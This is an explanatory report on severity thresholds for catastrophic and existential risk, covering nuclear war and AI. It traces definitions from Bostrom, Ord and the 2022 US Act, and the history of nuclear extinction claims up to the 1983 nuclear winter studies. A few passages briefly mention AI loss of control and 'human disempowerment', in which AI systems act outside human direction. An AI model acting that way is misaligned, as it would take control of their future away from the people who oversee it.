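# Catastrophic or Existential? How the Severity Line Was Contested for Nuclear War and Is Drawn for AI

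## What separates a catastrophe from an existential catastrophe?

A global catastrophe is an event that does very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity later recovers. The narrower term "existential catastrophe" covers only human extinction, meaning the death of every human being with no successors, and other events that permanently destroy most of the value humanity's future could have had. The two world wars were global catastrophes, but as far as anyone can tell, no existential catastrophe has happened.

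The hard cases fall between the two. In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive but lose advanced civilisation and never rebuild it. Billions of deaths might lead to such a collapse or to a terrible century followed by recovery, and nobody could be sure which in the first year. People have argued since the 1940s over whether nuclear war could do permanent damage. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a further difficulty because one outcome that worries researchers is a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people are still alive but cannot regain control.

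This report covers where the line between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe falls for nuclear war and for AI, and how moving that line changes forecasts, laws and priorities.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). He graded risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which gives six categories. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

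Bostrom classed even a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from either. Nuclear war could fall on either side of the line, depending on whether the survivors could recover. An all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have had effects lasting long enough to count as terminal. A smaller exchange, for instance between India and Pakistan, would not count as existential because it would not permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

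An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom set a low bar for that chance. An all-out nuclear war is an existential risk if people cannot be sure it would leave survivors, even if it would in fact leave many. Writers often blur the two terms. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of a paper on pandemics by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assigned each pandemic of a certain type a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". They presumably meant a chance of causing extinction, since the phrase literally means a chance of causing a chance of catastrophe.

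Bostrom later revised the definition, in a paper that circulated in 2012 and appeared in 2013 as *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new wording, quoted by Convergence Analysis, refers to "premature extinction" and to the destruction of life's potential "for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes extinction after a long history in which humanity had done all it could hope to do. A civilisation could also keep growing in wealth and power and still count as an existential catastrophe if nothing desirable could ever come of it.

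In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) shortens the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He divides existential catastrophes by what survives. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form. Ord treats all three as cases of lock-in, in which an arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent.

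An existential catastrophe can happen without violence or immediate suffering. One example that Convergence Analysis quotes from Ord is a world that irrevocably gives up further technological progress. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child suffers nothing at the time, but the loss shows up decades later.

Ord deliberately left vague how much potential must be lost for a catastrophe to be existential. The loss may be total or nearly total, and a collapse still counts if a remote chance of recovery remains. Convergence Analysis would require the loss of "the vast majority" of potential and put smaller permanent losses in a separate category. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has since tried to define the idea formally, but in ordinary use, what counts as "most of the value" remains a matter of judgement.

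### Deaths, shares and permanence

A severity threshold is the level of harm at which an outcome passes into a worse category. Analysts have set it by the number of deaths or dollars lost, by the share of humanity killed, or by whether the harm is permanent.

The best-known figures for a global catastrophe come from Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The book uses "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, would not count as a global catastrophe, while one that killed 10 million or cost 10 trillion dollars, such as an influenza pandemic, would count even if some region escaped it entirely. Both pairs of figures equate one death with a million dollars, though Bostrom and Cirkovic did not argue for that rate.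 The higher figures are a thousand times the lower ones, and they saw no need to draw an exact line between them.

People now cite 10 million deaths as the definition of a global catastrophe, but the number began as an example of something clearly above the threshold. Readers treated it as the threshold itself. In a review of the book, Baum (2009) already gave "roughly 10 million deaths" or 10 trillion dollars as the editors' definition. A later paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction adapted the same figures into a test, with "over 10 million fatalities" as the threshold.

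A death count is useful because it applies to any hazard and to past events. Bostrom and Cirkovic could list the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward as global catastrophes without settling any question about the future. But humanity survived all of these, so the threshold they crossed can't be used to distinguish survivable disasters from final ones.

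A numerical threshold also covers harms that nobody meant to include. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, points out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Since no one calls these global catastrophes, the definition seems to assume a new event with a sudden onset. That assumption excludes slow harms such as those of climate change. A test based only on deaths and dollars also leaves out the breakdown of governments.

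A threshold set as a share of humanity adjusts for population size, unlike a fixed death count. Ten million deaths in the eighth century, at the time of the An Shi Rebellion in China, were a far larger share of the world's population than 10 million would be today. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that supports work on these risks, sets its threshold at 10 per cent of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the field.

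With about 8.2 billion people alive, the thresholds lie very far apart:

| Threshold | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 10 million (0.12 per cent) | 8.19 billion |
| 10 per cent dead | 820 million | 7.38 billion |
| 99 per cent dead | 8.118 billion | 82 million |
| 99.99 per cent dead | 8.199 billion | 820,000 |
| Extinction | 8.2 billion | 0 |

The 10 per cent threshold requires 82 times as many deaths as the threshold of 10 million. At 99 per cent the multiple is about 812. Going from 99 to 99.99 per cent adds about 81 million deaths, an increase of 1 per cent, but cuts the number of survivors by a factor of a hundred, from 82 million (roughly the population of Germany) to 820,000 (that of a mid-sized city). The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the step from almost everyone dead to everyone dead was worse than all the steps before it, which is hard to see from the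 table's deaths column alone.

Even the share of people who survive leaves out most of what their future would depend on. Eighty-two million survivors in one region with working farms and a power grid would be in a different position from the same number scattered in small bands across six continents under a darkened sky.

Permanence has no row in the table because it could apply to any of the rows. A worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow might count as permanent even if it killed no one, while a war that left 820,000 people alive might not if their descendants rebuilt. According to the entry on existential catastrophe in the EA Forum, an online forum of the effective altruism movement, a collapse must be both global and irreversible to be existential, and a global collapse that people could reverse is only a global catastrophe.

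### Why permanence is a forecast

Thresholds based on the number or share of people killed have the advantage that they can be checked afterwards. After a war, surviving officials could compare censuses and establish, within some margin, whether deaths had passed 10 million or 10 per cent. They would still disagree over details such as whether a string of famines is one event or several. Bostrom and Cirkovic admit that the length of their own historical list depends on how one divides up misfortunes. But these are ordinary disputes among historians, and more evidence helps to settle them.

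More evidence helps much less in judging whether a collapse is permanent. Suppose that fifty years after a nuclear war, 82 million people are alive and none of them has electricity. That collapse could be permanent, or recovery could begin in year 200. Rebuilding would show that the collapse was not existential, but however long the survivors' descendants failed to rebuild, they could not be certain that it was, because they might still succeed as long as any of them were alive.

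Calling an event existential while people are still alive is therefore a forecast about recovery, and there is little evidence to base it on. Willis and colleagues describe the processes by which civilisation might or might not recover as "poorly understood". Industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so there is no record of how often it recovers. Societies have learned to handle fires, floods and epidemics by trial and error. Bostrom made it a defining feature of existential risks that this approach cannot work, because humanity would not recover from the first error.

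For slow disasters, Ord dates the existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come generations before the worst effects. People could therefore live through an existential catastrophe without noticing. This is a strange implication, but it is hard to avoid if the definition depends on what humanity could still become. The alternative, counting only harm that has already occurred, would mean calling a disaster existential only when it was too late to do anything about it.

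### The 2022 Act and RAND's assessment

The US Congress defined both terms in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation law. The definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk means the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. Neither definition contains a number or mentions permanence.

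So the Act draws its line at extinction, well beyond where Bostrom and Ord put theirs. Under American law, an unrecoverable collapse with survivors is not an existential risk, and it falls in the same category as a serious worldwide setback that people could repair in twenty years. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), which Senator Rob Portman and three colleagues introduced that June, came a little closer to marking the difference because it defined global catastrophic risk to include events that would "harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation. The enacted definition lacks the word "destroy", so the permanent loss of civilisation counts as a very large setback. By contrast, the United Nations disaster office includes "the irreversible end of development" as well as extinction in its account of existential risk.

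The Act also requires a report to Congress every ten years, with expert estimates of both kinds of risk over the following thirty years. The U.S. Code calls for separate estimates of how likely the events are and how much harm they would do. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND to do the first assessment, which Willis and colleagues published in 2024. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

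The RAND team adopted the statute's two terms but interpreted them more broadly than the wording requires. They observe that even extinction has more than one meaning. Some writers require a population of zero, while others, including the organisers of a large forecasting tournament, have counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. Writers also disagree about who would count as human, and so about whether humanity would continue if people uploaded their minds to computers.

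The team's main addition is to place the collapse of civilisation between the Act's two categories. They define collapse as a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, usually with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. A global catastrophe can cause such a collapse, which can then lead to extinction. For example, the survivors might no longer be able to deflect an asteroid, or they might inherit nuclear materials and pathogens without the institutions that had kept them safe. A disaster's category therefore depends on what it leads to as well as how many people it kills at first, so an analyst who counts the dead at the end of the first year may choose the wrong one.

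For the same reason, the team did not rely on the threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars alone. They also assessed each hazard on several kinds of consequence, including deaths to the nearest order of magnitude, damage to ecosystems and the instability of societies. This describes each hazard more fully but does not give readers a single line for sorting one hazard from another.

For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues list hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, and ecological damage severe enough that it could cause human extinction. For AI, they list the worsening of other catastrophic risks, the destabilising of social and economic systems, and possibly "human disempowerment", in which people could lose power over their future but survive. Under the Act's definition, disempowerment that everyone survived could be a global catastrophe at most. Under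 Ord's, it would be existential if it were permanent and destroyed most of the future's value.

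## Which nuclear dangers were thought able to end humanity before 1983?

Before 1983, scientists and writers had proposed three ways in which nuclear weapons might kill everyone: a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, fallout might poison the whole planet, or explosions might destroy the ozone layer. Since then, most of the argument over nuclear extinction has concerned a fourth, nuclear winter, the global cooling and darkness that soot from burning cities could cause. To cause extinction, any of these would have to kill people thousands of miles from the fighting, because a war could kill hundreds of millions of people near its targets without coming close to ending humanity.

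Scouras (2019) reviews the same three mechanisms in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* and concludes that people had "erroneously argued" that these mechanisms could lead to extinction. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what each claim was and how it failed.

### Ignition of the atmosphere

In July 1942, three years before the first atomic test, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer led a seminar at Berkeley on the physics of the bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller hoped to use the heat of an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and so make a much larger bomb. In a 1991 interview, published in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller then asked what the same heat would do to air. Two nitrogen nuclei could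 fuse, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet.

Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Konopinski later worked through the problem in more detail, and he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the result in a secret 1946 report.

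Their calculation compares the rate at which heated air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. When hot nitrogen nuclei collide, some of the collisions release energy by fusion. But the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past a nucleus, and air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. Both rates change with temperature, so the three physicists looked for a temperature at which the gain would catch up with the loss, but found none. The losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains", they wrote, in a summary that appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

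Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists made pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that nuclei moving fast enough to touch would always fuse, that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all of this energy would stay where it could heat the air. Even so, they found that the air would lose more energy than it gained. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to anywhere near that temperature. A bomb that could would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In that much hot air, escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy.

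Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that an ocean with twenty times its real concentration of deuterium could sustain a fusion reaction if a 20-million-megaton bomb exploded in it. The real oceans and atmosphere could not sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

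In the best-known version of the story, reported by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, Compton approved the test only after calculating that the odds of ignition were low enough. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives his limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any odds, because ignition was "simply impossible". His claim was stronger than the wording of the 1946 report, though later work supported it.

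A calculation can also be wrong because the people making it don't know something relevant. In 1954 the American designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected six megatons and got 15, according to a caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' reprint of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). They were off by a factor of 2.5, which is larger than the factor of 1.6 by which losses exceeded gains at the worst temperature. The two factors measure different things, and the second applied only to temperatures that no bomb could produce. Still, the 1946 report's call for more work is easy to understand.

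### Worldwide fallout

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Radioactivity soon became the main fear. By March 1947 Reines was estimating, in the Los Alamos report *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947), how many atomic bombs it would take to cause such pollution.

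In a radio discussion on 26 February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard described how a hydrogen bomb could be designed to kill everyone on Earth. The University of Chicago printed the discussion as Bethe, Brown and colleagues' *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). Szilard explained that a suitable element placed around the bomb would absorb its neutrons and become radioactive. The explosion would scatter the element as dust, which would settle over the whole Earth within a few years. Generalist Academy's *Doomsday device* (2021) reproduces an exchange in which he agreed that 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported his figure for the neutrons as 50 tons, and NZPA's *Power of New Bomb* named cobalt as one of the possible elements. A cobalt atom weighs about 59 times as much as a neutron and needs to absorb only one, so 50 tons of neutrons could in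 principle make some 3,000 tons of radioactive cobalt.

Szilard wanted to show where the technology was heading, not to urge anyone to build the device. James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked the idea later that year and estimated that such a bomb would cost $4 billion to $40 billion and take perhaps five or ten years to make. He found that it might kill almost everyone but doubted that it could kill the last person. The newspaper story about his findings nevertheless ran under the headline *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*.

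Other people feared the fallout from an ordinary nuclear war. In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and other scientists signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race" (quoted in Beard and Bronson, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, 2023). It said most of the victims would die slowly, of disease. Two years later Nevil Shute published *On the Beach*, a novel in which people in Melbourne wait for fallout from a war in the Northern Hemisphere to reach them, and no one survives. Scouras credits the novel and its 1959 film adaptation with deepening the public's dread.

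Ordinary fallout is less deadly at that distance than Shute's readers might have thought, partly because it decays. It is a mixture of many radioactive substances, most of them short-lived. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold each time the age of the fallout increases sevenfold. (More exactly, the rate is proportional to the time since the explosion raised to the power of −1.2.) Suppose that one hour after an explosion the dose rate at some spot is 1,000 units an hour:

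| Time after the explosion | Units per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 |
| 7 hours | 100 |
| 49 hours (2 days) | 10 |
| 343 hours (2 weeks) | 1 |
| 2,401 hours (14 weeks) | 0.1 |

The total dose falls less steeply than the table might suggest. By the same rule, a person who stayed in the open at this spot would receive about 4,200 units in the first year, including about 3,400 in the first two weeks. A shelter that kept out nine-tenths of the radiation for those two weeks would cut the year's total to about 1,100. If the same material took two weeks to arrive, a person in the open would receive about 740 units from it during the rest of the year.

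That last figure assumes that the cloud does not thin as it travels, when in fact it thins enormously. The heavier particles fall downwind of the explosion within a few days, and the rest spread over a large part of the globe. Martin, in *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982), concluded that long-term fallout from a major war would raise rates of cancer and genetic defects by a small percentage. It might affect tens of millions of people over several decades, but it would not threaten the species.

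Radioactive cobalt decays too slowly for people to wait it out in a shelter. Its half-life is a little over five years, so 99.5 per cent of it would remain after two weeks, and its radiation would take about 53 years to fall to a thousandth of its initial level. A cobalt bomb is limited by the amount of material required and the difficulty of spreading it evenly enough that nobody finds a clean place to live. Nobody has refuted Szilard's idea the way Weaver and Wood refuted ignition. The threat stayed hypothetical because no state has acknowledged building such a weapon.

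Martin found only two serious arguments that radiation from the existing kinds of weapon could cause extinction. Ernest Sternglass had suggested that strontium-90 might do so through genetic defects, but almost no other scientists supported him. Bernard Feld had argued that the fission of enough warheads would release a lethal dose worldwide. Martin estimated that this would take at least ten times the stockpiles of the time, and that even then fallout would be so uneven that many people would survive.

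### The ozone layer

The third mechanism, ozone loss, came to public attention in 1974. A nuclear fireball heats air so strongly that nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides, and the fireball of a large bomb carries them into the stratosphere. There they act as catalysts in destroying ozone: a molecule of nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a later reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule. With less ozone, more solar ultraviolet light reaches the ground, including in countries where no bombs fell.

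The US National Research Council estimated in a 1975 study that a war of about 10,000 megatons would remove 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent over the Southern. The layer would largely recover within about a decade. Martin, who drew on the study, expected more skin cancer, most of it non-lethal, and perhaps some effect on crops, but thought widespread death very unlikely. The danger was also shrinking, because the United States and the Soviet Union were replacing their largest warheads with a greater number of smaller ones, and explosions of less than a megaton put little nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere.

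Some doubt remained about the chemistry, and much more about the biology. John Hampson, one of the scientists who had raised the alarm, believed that high-altitude explosions could still cause severe ozone losses, and by 1982 nobody had fully evaluated his arguments. Estimating ozone loss was also easier than predicting how years of strong ultraviolet light would affect crops, insects and plankton at the same time.

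The journalist Jonathan Schell built his case on that kind of ignorance. *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), first published as articles in the *New Yorker*, opens with a section called "A Republic of Insects and Grass", which lists the loss of ozone among several global effects that might together end human life. Schell did not say that they would, although the book is known for a much less cautious claim. In a passage that Scouras quotes, he wrote that it would be a "misrepresentation" either to call extinction certain or to rule it out. *The End of the Future*, in the London Review of Books, summarized his conclusion as being that a nuclear war "could conceivably" exterminate humanity.

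### Martin's critique

Brian Martin, who worked in the mathematics department of the Australian National University, thought the peace movement had convinced itself without evidence that nuclear war would end humanity. In his 1982 critique, he estimated that a major nuclear war would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, mostly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Famine and epidemics might kill several hundred million more. About four billion people, roughly nine-tenths of humanity, would survive, most of them physically unharmed. That toll is close to the 10 per cent threshold for a global catastrophe but far short of extinction.

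Martin also disputed the popular notion of "overkill", the claim that the superpowers could kill everyone several times over. The calculation behind it assumes that deaths rise in proportion to explosive power. If the 13-kiloton Hiroshima bomb killed 130,000 people, then 6,500 megatons, half a million times as much, should kill 65 billion. Martin compared this to saying that the oceans hold enough water to drown everyone on Earth many times. A bomb a thousand times larger dropped on Hiroshima could not have killed a thousand times as many people, because only about 250,000 were there.

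Martin spends most of his article on why people believed in extinction anyway. For the general public, he suggests, believing that nuclear war would end everything removes any reason to act against it or to imagine living through the aftermath. Activists whose warnings have no effect are tempted to make them more extreme. Those who give their time to the bomb rather than to hunger or poverty may want the bomb to be the larger problem. They may also assume that military estimates must be too low, and so confuse the size of a danger with how strongly they oppose it. Martin thought all this harmed the movement by encouraging despair and leaving activists with no plans for emergency rule and the arrest of dissidents, which he considered a likely result of a limited war.

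Martin offered these explanations as possibilities for discussion and had no surveys to show how common each motive was. Nor could these explanations show that the belief was false, since a person can hold a true belief for a bad reason. His case against extinction rests on the physical estimates. In *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984), a reply to a later article by Martin, the atmospheric scientist Barrie Pittock objected to the psychology, complaining that phrases like "doomsday beliefs" lumped together many different statements by sincere people. Martin responded that scientific facts could not settle the political question, because the two sides started from different values.

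Martin himself acknowledged in a note that the physical estimates could be incomplete, and thought it likely that "further major hazards are yet to be studied". Scientists had first publicly raised the ozone problem in 1974, almost thirty years after Hiroshima, and had described the effect of smoke on sunlight only in 1982. In *The global health effects of nuclear war*, published in December 1982, Martin wrote that smoke might cut sunlight by 90 per cent or more across the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere for several months. The first nuclear winter studies came out the following year.

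### Worst-case reasoning and the record of failure

Schell could answer estimates like Martin's without refuting them. Extinction is irreversible, and he considered it immeasurably worse than any massacre that leaves survivors. He therefore argued that once people know a war might cause it, they should act as though they knew it would. Bostrom later made a similar point about trial and error. Even Scouras, who accuses some campaigners of "doom mongering", grants that worst-case thinking seems appropriate for threats of extinction.

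The reply is a good reason to investigate a danger and to leave a wide margin of safety. It goes too far as a rule for action, because it gives every danger that nobody has excluded the same weight as a certainty. Under that rule, Teller's question in July 1942 would have been enough to stop the bomb project, whereas Bethe responded by doing the calculation. The rule also gives no estimate of how likely extinction is, though readers of Schell could easily think it does. Bethe made a related complaint when the ignition story resurfaced in 1976. He wrote that there were plenty of good reasons to oppose nuclear war and no need to add a false one.

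Scouras's account of successive errors fits public opinion better than it fits the science. Ignition was hardly an error, because a physicist raised it as a question and his colleagues answered it correctly three years before anyone exploded a bomb. The popular belief that ordinary fallout would kill everyone was a mistake. Szilard's claim about cobalt was conditional on a weapon that did not exist, and most of it held up when Arnold checked it. The threat to the ozone layer was also real. Where people went wrong, they inferred the death of every human being from a serious worldwide effect, a step Schell did not take.

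Three failed mechanisms are far too few to justify dismissing a fourth. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much to discount it. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or one in five after three failures. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, and these were not, since knowing how nitrogen nuclei collide doesn't help anyone work out how much smoke a burning city makes.

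Past errors are still evidence of how reliable the people making the claims are, and those errors ran in both directions. Campaigners and newspapers had overstated the danger before, which is a reason to check the next claim carefully, but experts had also been slow to notice large effects. Scouras himself describes how Starfish Prime, a 1962 nuclear test in space, produced an unexpectedly large electromagnetic pulse, and he concludes that analysts can only put lower bounds on the harm a nuclear war would do.

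Humanity's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a mechanism that had ended humanity. It is also evidence about only one of the three mechanisms. More than a thousand nuclear tests have failed to ignite the air, but no one has fought the kind of war that would test the claims about fallout and ozone. Scouras does not treat the earlier failures as settling the matter either. Scouras, Ice and Proper's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) lists ignition, fallout and ozone loss among the earlier concerns about the atmosphere, and still describes nuclear winter as potentially the most severe consequence of a nuclear war.

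## How did the first nuclear winter studies reach the claim of extinction, and what became of it?

The warning about smoke that Martin passed on in December 1982 came from Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, and John Birks, of the University of Colorado. Earlier researchers had studied what the explosions themselves would put into the air, such as fallout and nitrogen oxides. In a 1982 article for the Swedish journal *Ambio*, Crutzen and Birks argued that the forests and cities set on fire would give off enough smoke to block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere. According to Scouras and colleagues, the two expected famine and disease to afflict all but a few of the war's survivors, but did not try to calculate how cold it would get.

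### The 1983 model

Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, came to study the climate effects of nuclear war through research on Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet. The dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, which warmed the air around it and left the ground colder than usual. Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth, and their results agreed well with the measured cooling, generally a fraction of a degree. They then turned to nuclear war with Thomas Ackerman and Richard Turco, a specialist in the effects of nuclear weapons who coined the term "nuclear winter". The five became known by their initials, TTAPS.

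Turco, Toon and colleagues published their results in *Science* on 23 December 1983 as *Nuclear Winter*. For each hypothetical war, they estimated how much dust and smoke the explosions would raise. A computer model then tracked the particles as they rose, clumped together and fell out, and calculated how much sunlight they absorbed at each height. The model was one-dimensional. It represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, with height but no latitude or longitude, so it could not simulate wind carrying smoke from one place to another.

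The team ran several dozen wars through the model. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the journal *Foreign Affairs*, described five of them:

| War | Total yield (megatons) | Yield on cities and industry (megatons) | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,400 |
| Military targets only, no fires | 3,000 | 0 | 2,250 |
| Cities only | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
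| Military targets only, severe dust | 5,000 | 0 | 700 |
| Largest war, severe assumptions | 10,000 | 1,500 | 16,160 |

In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities burned, with 10 grams of fuel on every square centimetre. About 13 teragrams (Tg), or 13 million tonnes, rose as smoke, which was 1.1 per cent of that fuel. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burned, with 1.5 grams of fuel per square centimetre and 3.6 per cent rising as smoke, which adds about 124 Tg. Suburbs therefore produced roughly nine-tenths of the smoke from built-up areas. Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, the total of 137 Tg would put only about half a gram of smoke above each square metre, but soot is so dark and fine that half a gram can block much of the sunlight.

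In the baseline case, daylight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. Sagan said temperatures in the interiors of the northern continents would fall by nearly 40 degrees to −25 °C and stay below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Scouras and colleagues give the low point as −20 °C, about a month after the war. They say temperatures stayed below average for 300 days, but the team's calculation ended there. For comparison, Sagan put the cooling of a typical ice age at about 10 degrees, though an ice age lasts for thousands of years.

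The 100-megaton war surprised the team most. It used a fiftieth of the baseline's explosive power and still brought on cold and darkness almost as severe, although temperatures recovered sooner. One reason is that the whole attack fell on the centres of 100 cities, using small warheads that are good at starting fires. Another is that the team assumed 3.3 per cent of the burned fuel in inner cities would become smoke, three times the share in the baseline.

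Turco and his co-authors called their results "necessarily imprecise", and Sagan described the main weaknesses. Winds would thin the smoke over the north, which by preliminary estimates might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent. Sagan left this correction out of the rest of his article to provide "a small margin of safety". Other omissions could have made the forecast too mild. In the model, for example, rain washed out smoke at every level of the lower atmosphere, but the upper part of that layer might be too dry for rain.

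### How extinction entered the argument

None of these calculations was about human survival. The strongest warning in the abstract of the paper by Turco and colleagues is of "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species". The claim about extinction came from a companion paper in the same issue of *Science*, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich, Harwell and colleagues, 1983). Sagan was one of its 20 authors. The paper grew out of an April 1983 meeting where 40 biologists considered how the predicted cold and darkness would affect living things.

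The first threat was to food. Two agricultural scientists had told Sagan that a temperature drop of 12 to 15 degrees alone would wipe out wheat and corn in the United States. Cities held about a week's supply of food, and survivors would have little hope of reaching stored grain once transport broke down. Fresh water would freeze. People who turned to wild plants and fish would find those dying too, because tropical species have little tolerance for cold and the plankton at the base of the ocean's food chain need light. Radiation and, after the smoke cleared, strong ultraviolet light would weaken resistance to disease. The biologists also worried that these stresses might do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody had tested this, even in an aquarium.

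All of this could kill billions of people in the north without ending the species. For humanity to go extinct, the cold would also have to cripple the Southern Hemisphere. This was the weakest part of the argument, because a model of one column of air cannot show smoke crossing the equator. Sagan relied instead on the behaviour of Martian dust storms and on early estimates that sun-heated smoke would change the winds and spread south within weeks. He expected milder effects in the south and allowed that farming might at first continue in Argentina, Australia and South Africa if the climate there changed little.

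Ehrlich and his co-authors cautiously concluded that the human population "conceivably could be reduced to prehistoric levels or below" and that extinction "cannot be excluded". The first outcome would still leave some people alive.

The public heard a stronger version first. On 30 October 1983, almost eight weeks before the two papers came out, the Sunday magazine *Parade* published Sagan (1983), *Nuclear Winter*. Sagan wrote that the population "would be reduced to prehistoric levels, or less", and that there seemed to be "a real possibility" of extinction. The biologists wrote only that the population "conceivably could" fall that far and that they could not exclude extinction. On 31 October, Sagan told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished the findings "were only a ghost story" (Fellman, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*).

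Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that the team might have missed something and that the effects might be more modest. But he added that past surprises had usually made nuclear war look worse, and asked where caution lay "with billions of lives at stake". In *Foreign Affairs* he also quoted a passage that he attributed to the biologists' forthcoming paper. According to that passage, "almost any realistic case" of nuclear war between the superpowers was likely to cause an extinction event at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Seitz (1986), in a hostile *Wall Street Journal* article titled *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, said that the passage had failed peer review and never appeared in *Science*. The published paper did include the much weaker statement that human extinction could not be excluded.

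### Sagan's arsenal threshold

Sagan also used the model to estimate, very roughly, that 500 to 2,000 warheads would be enough to set off the climatic catastrophe, a figure he meant for policymakers. This is a threshold for arsenal size rather than severity, since a war that crossed it might still leave most of humanity alive. The two superpowers then had about 18,000 strategic warheads (those meant for the other side's homeland), so Sagan called for a cut of more than 90 per cent, which would leave enough weapons to deter an attack but probably too few to cause a nuclear winter. By his count, the United States had passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

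He also used the threshold to argue against striking first. An attacker would need at least 2,200 warheads, and perhaps 4,500, to destroy the other side's missiles, bomber bases and command posts. An attack that large would exceed the threshold, so the attacker might freeze and starve even if the other side never fired back.

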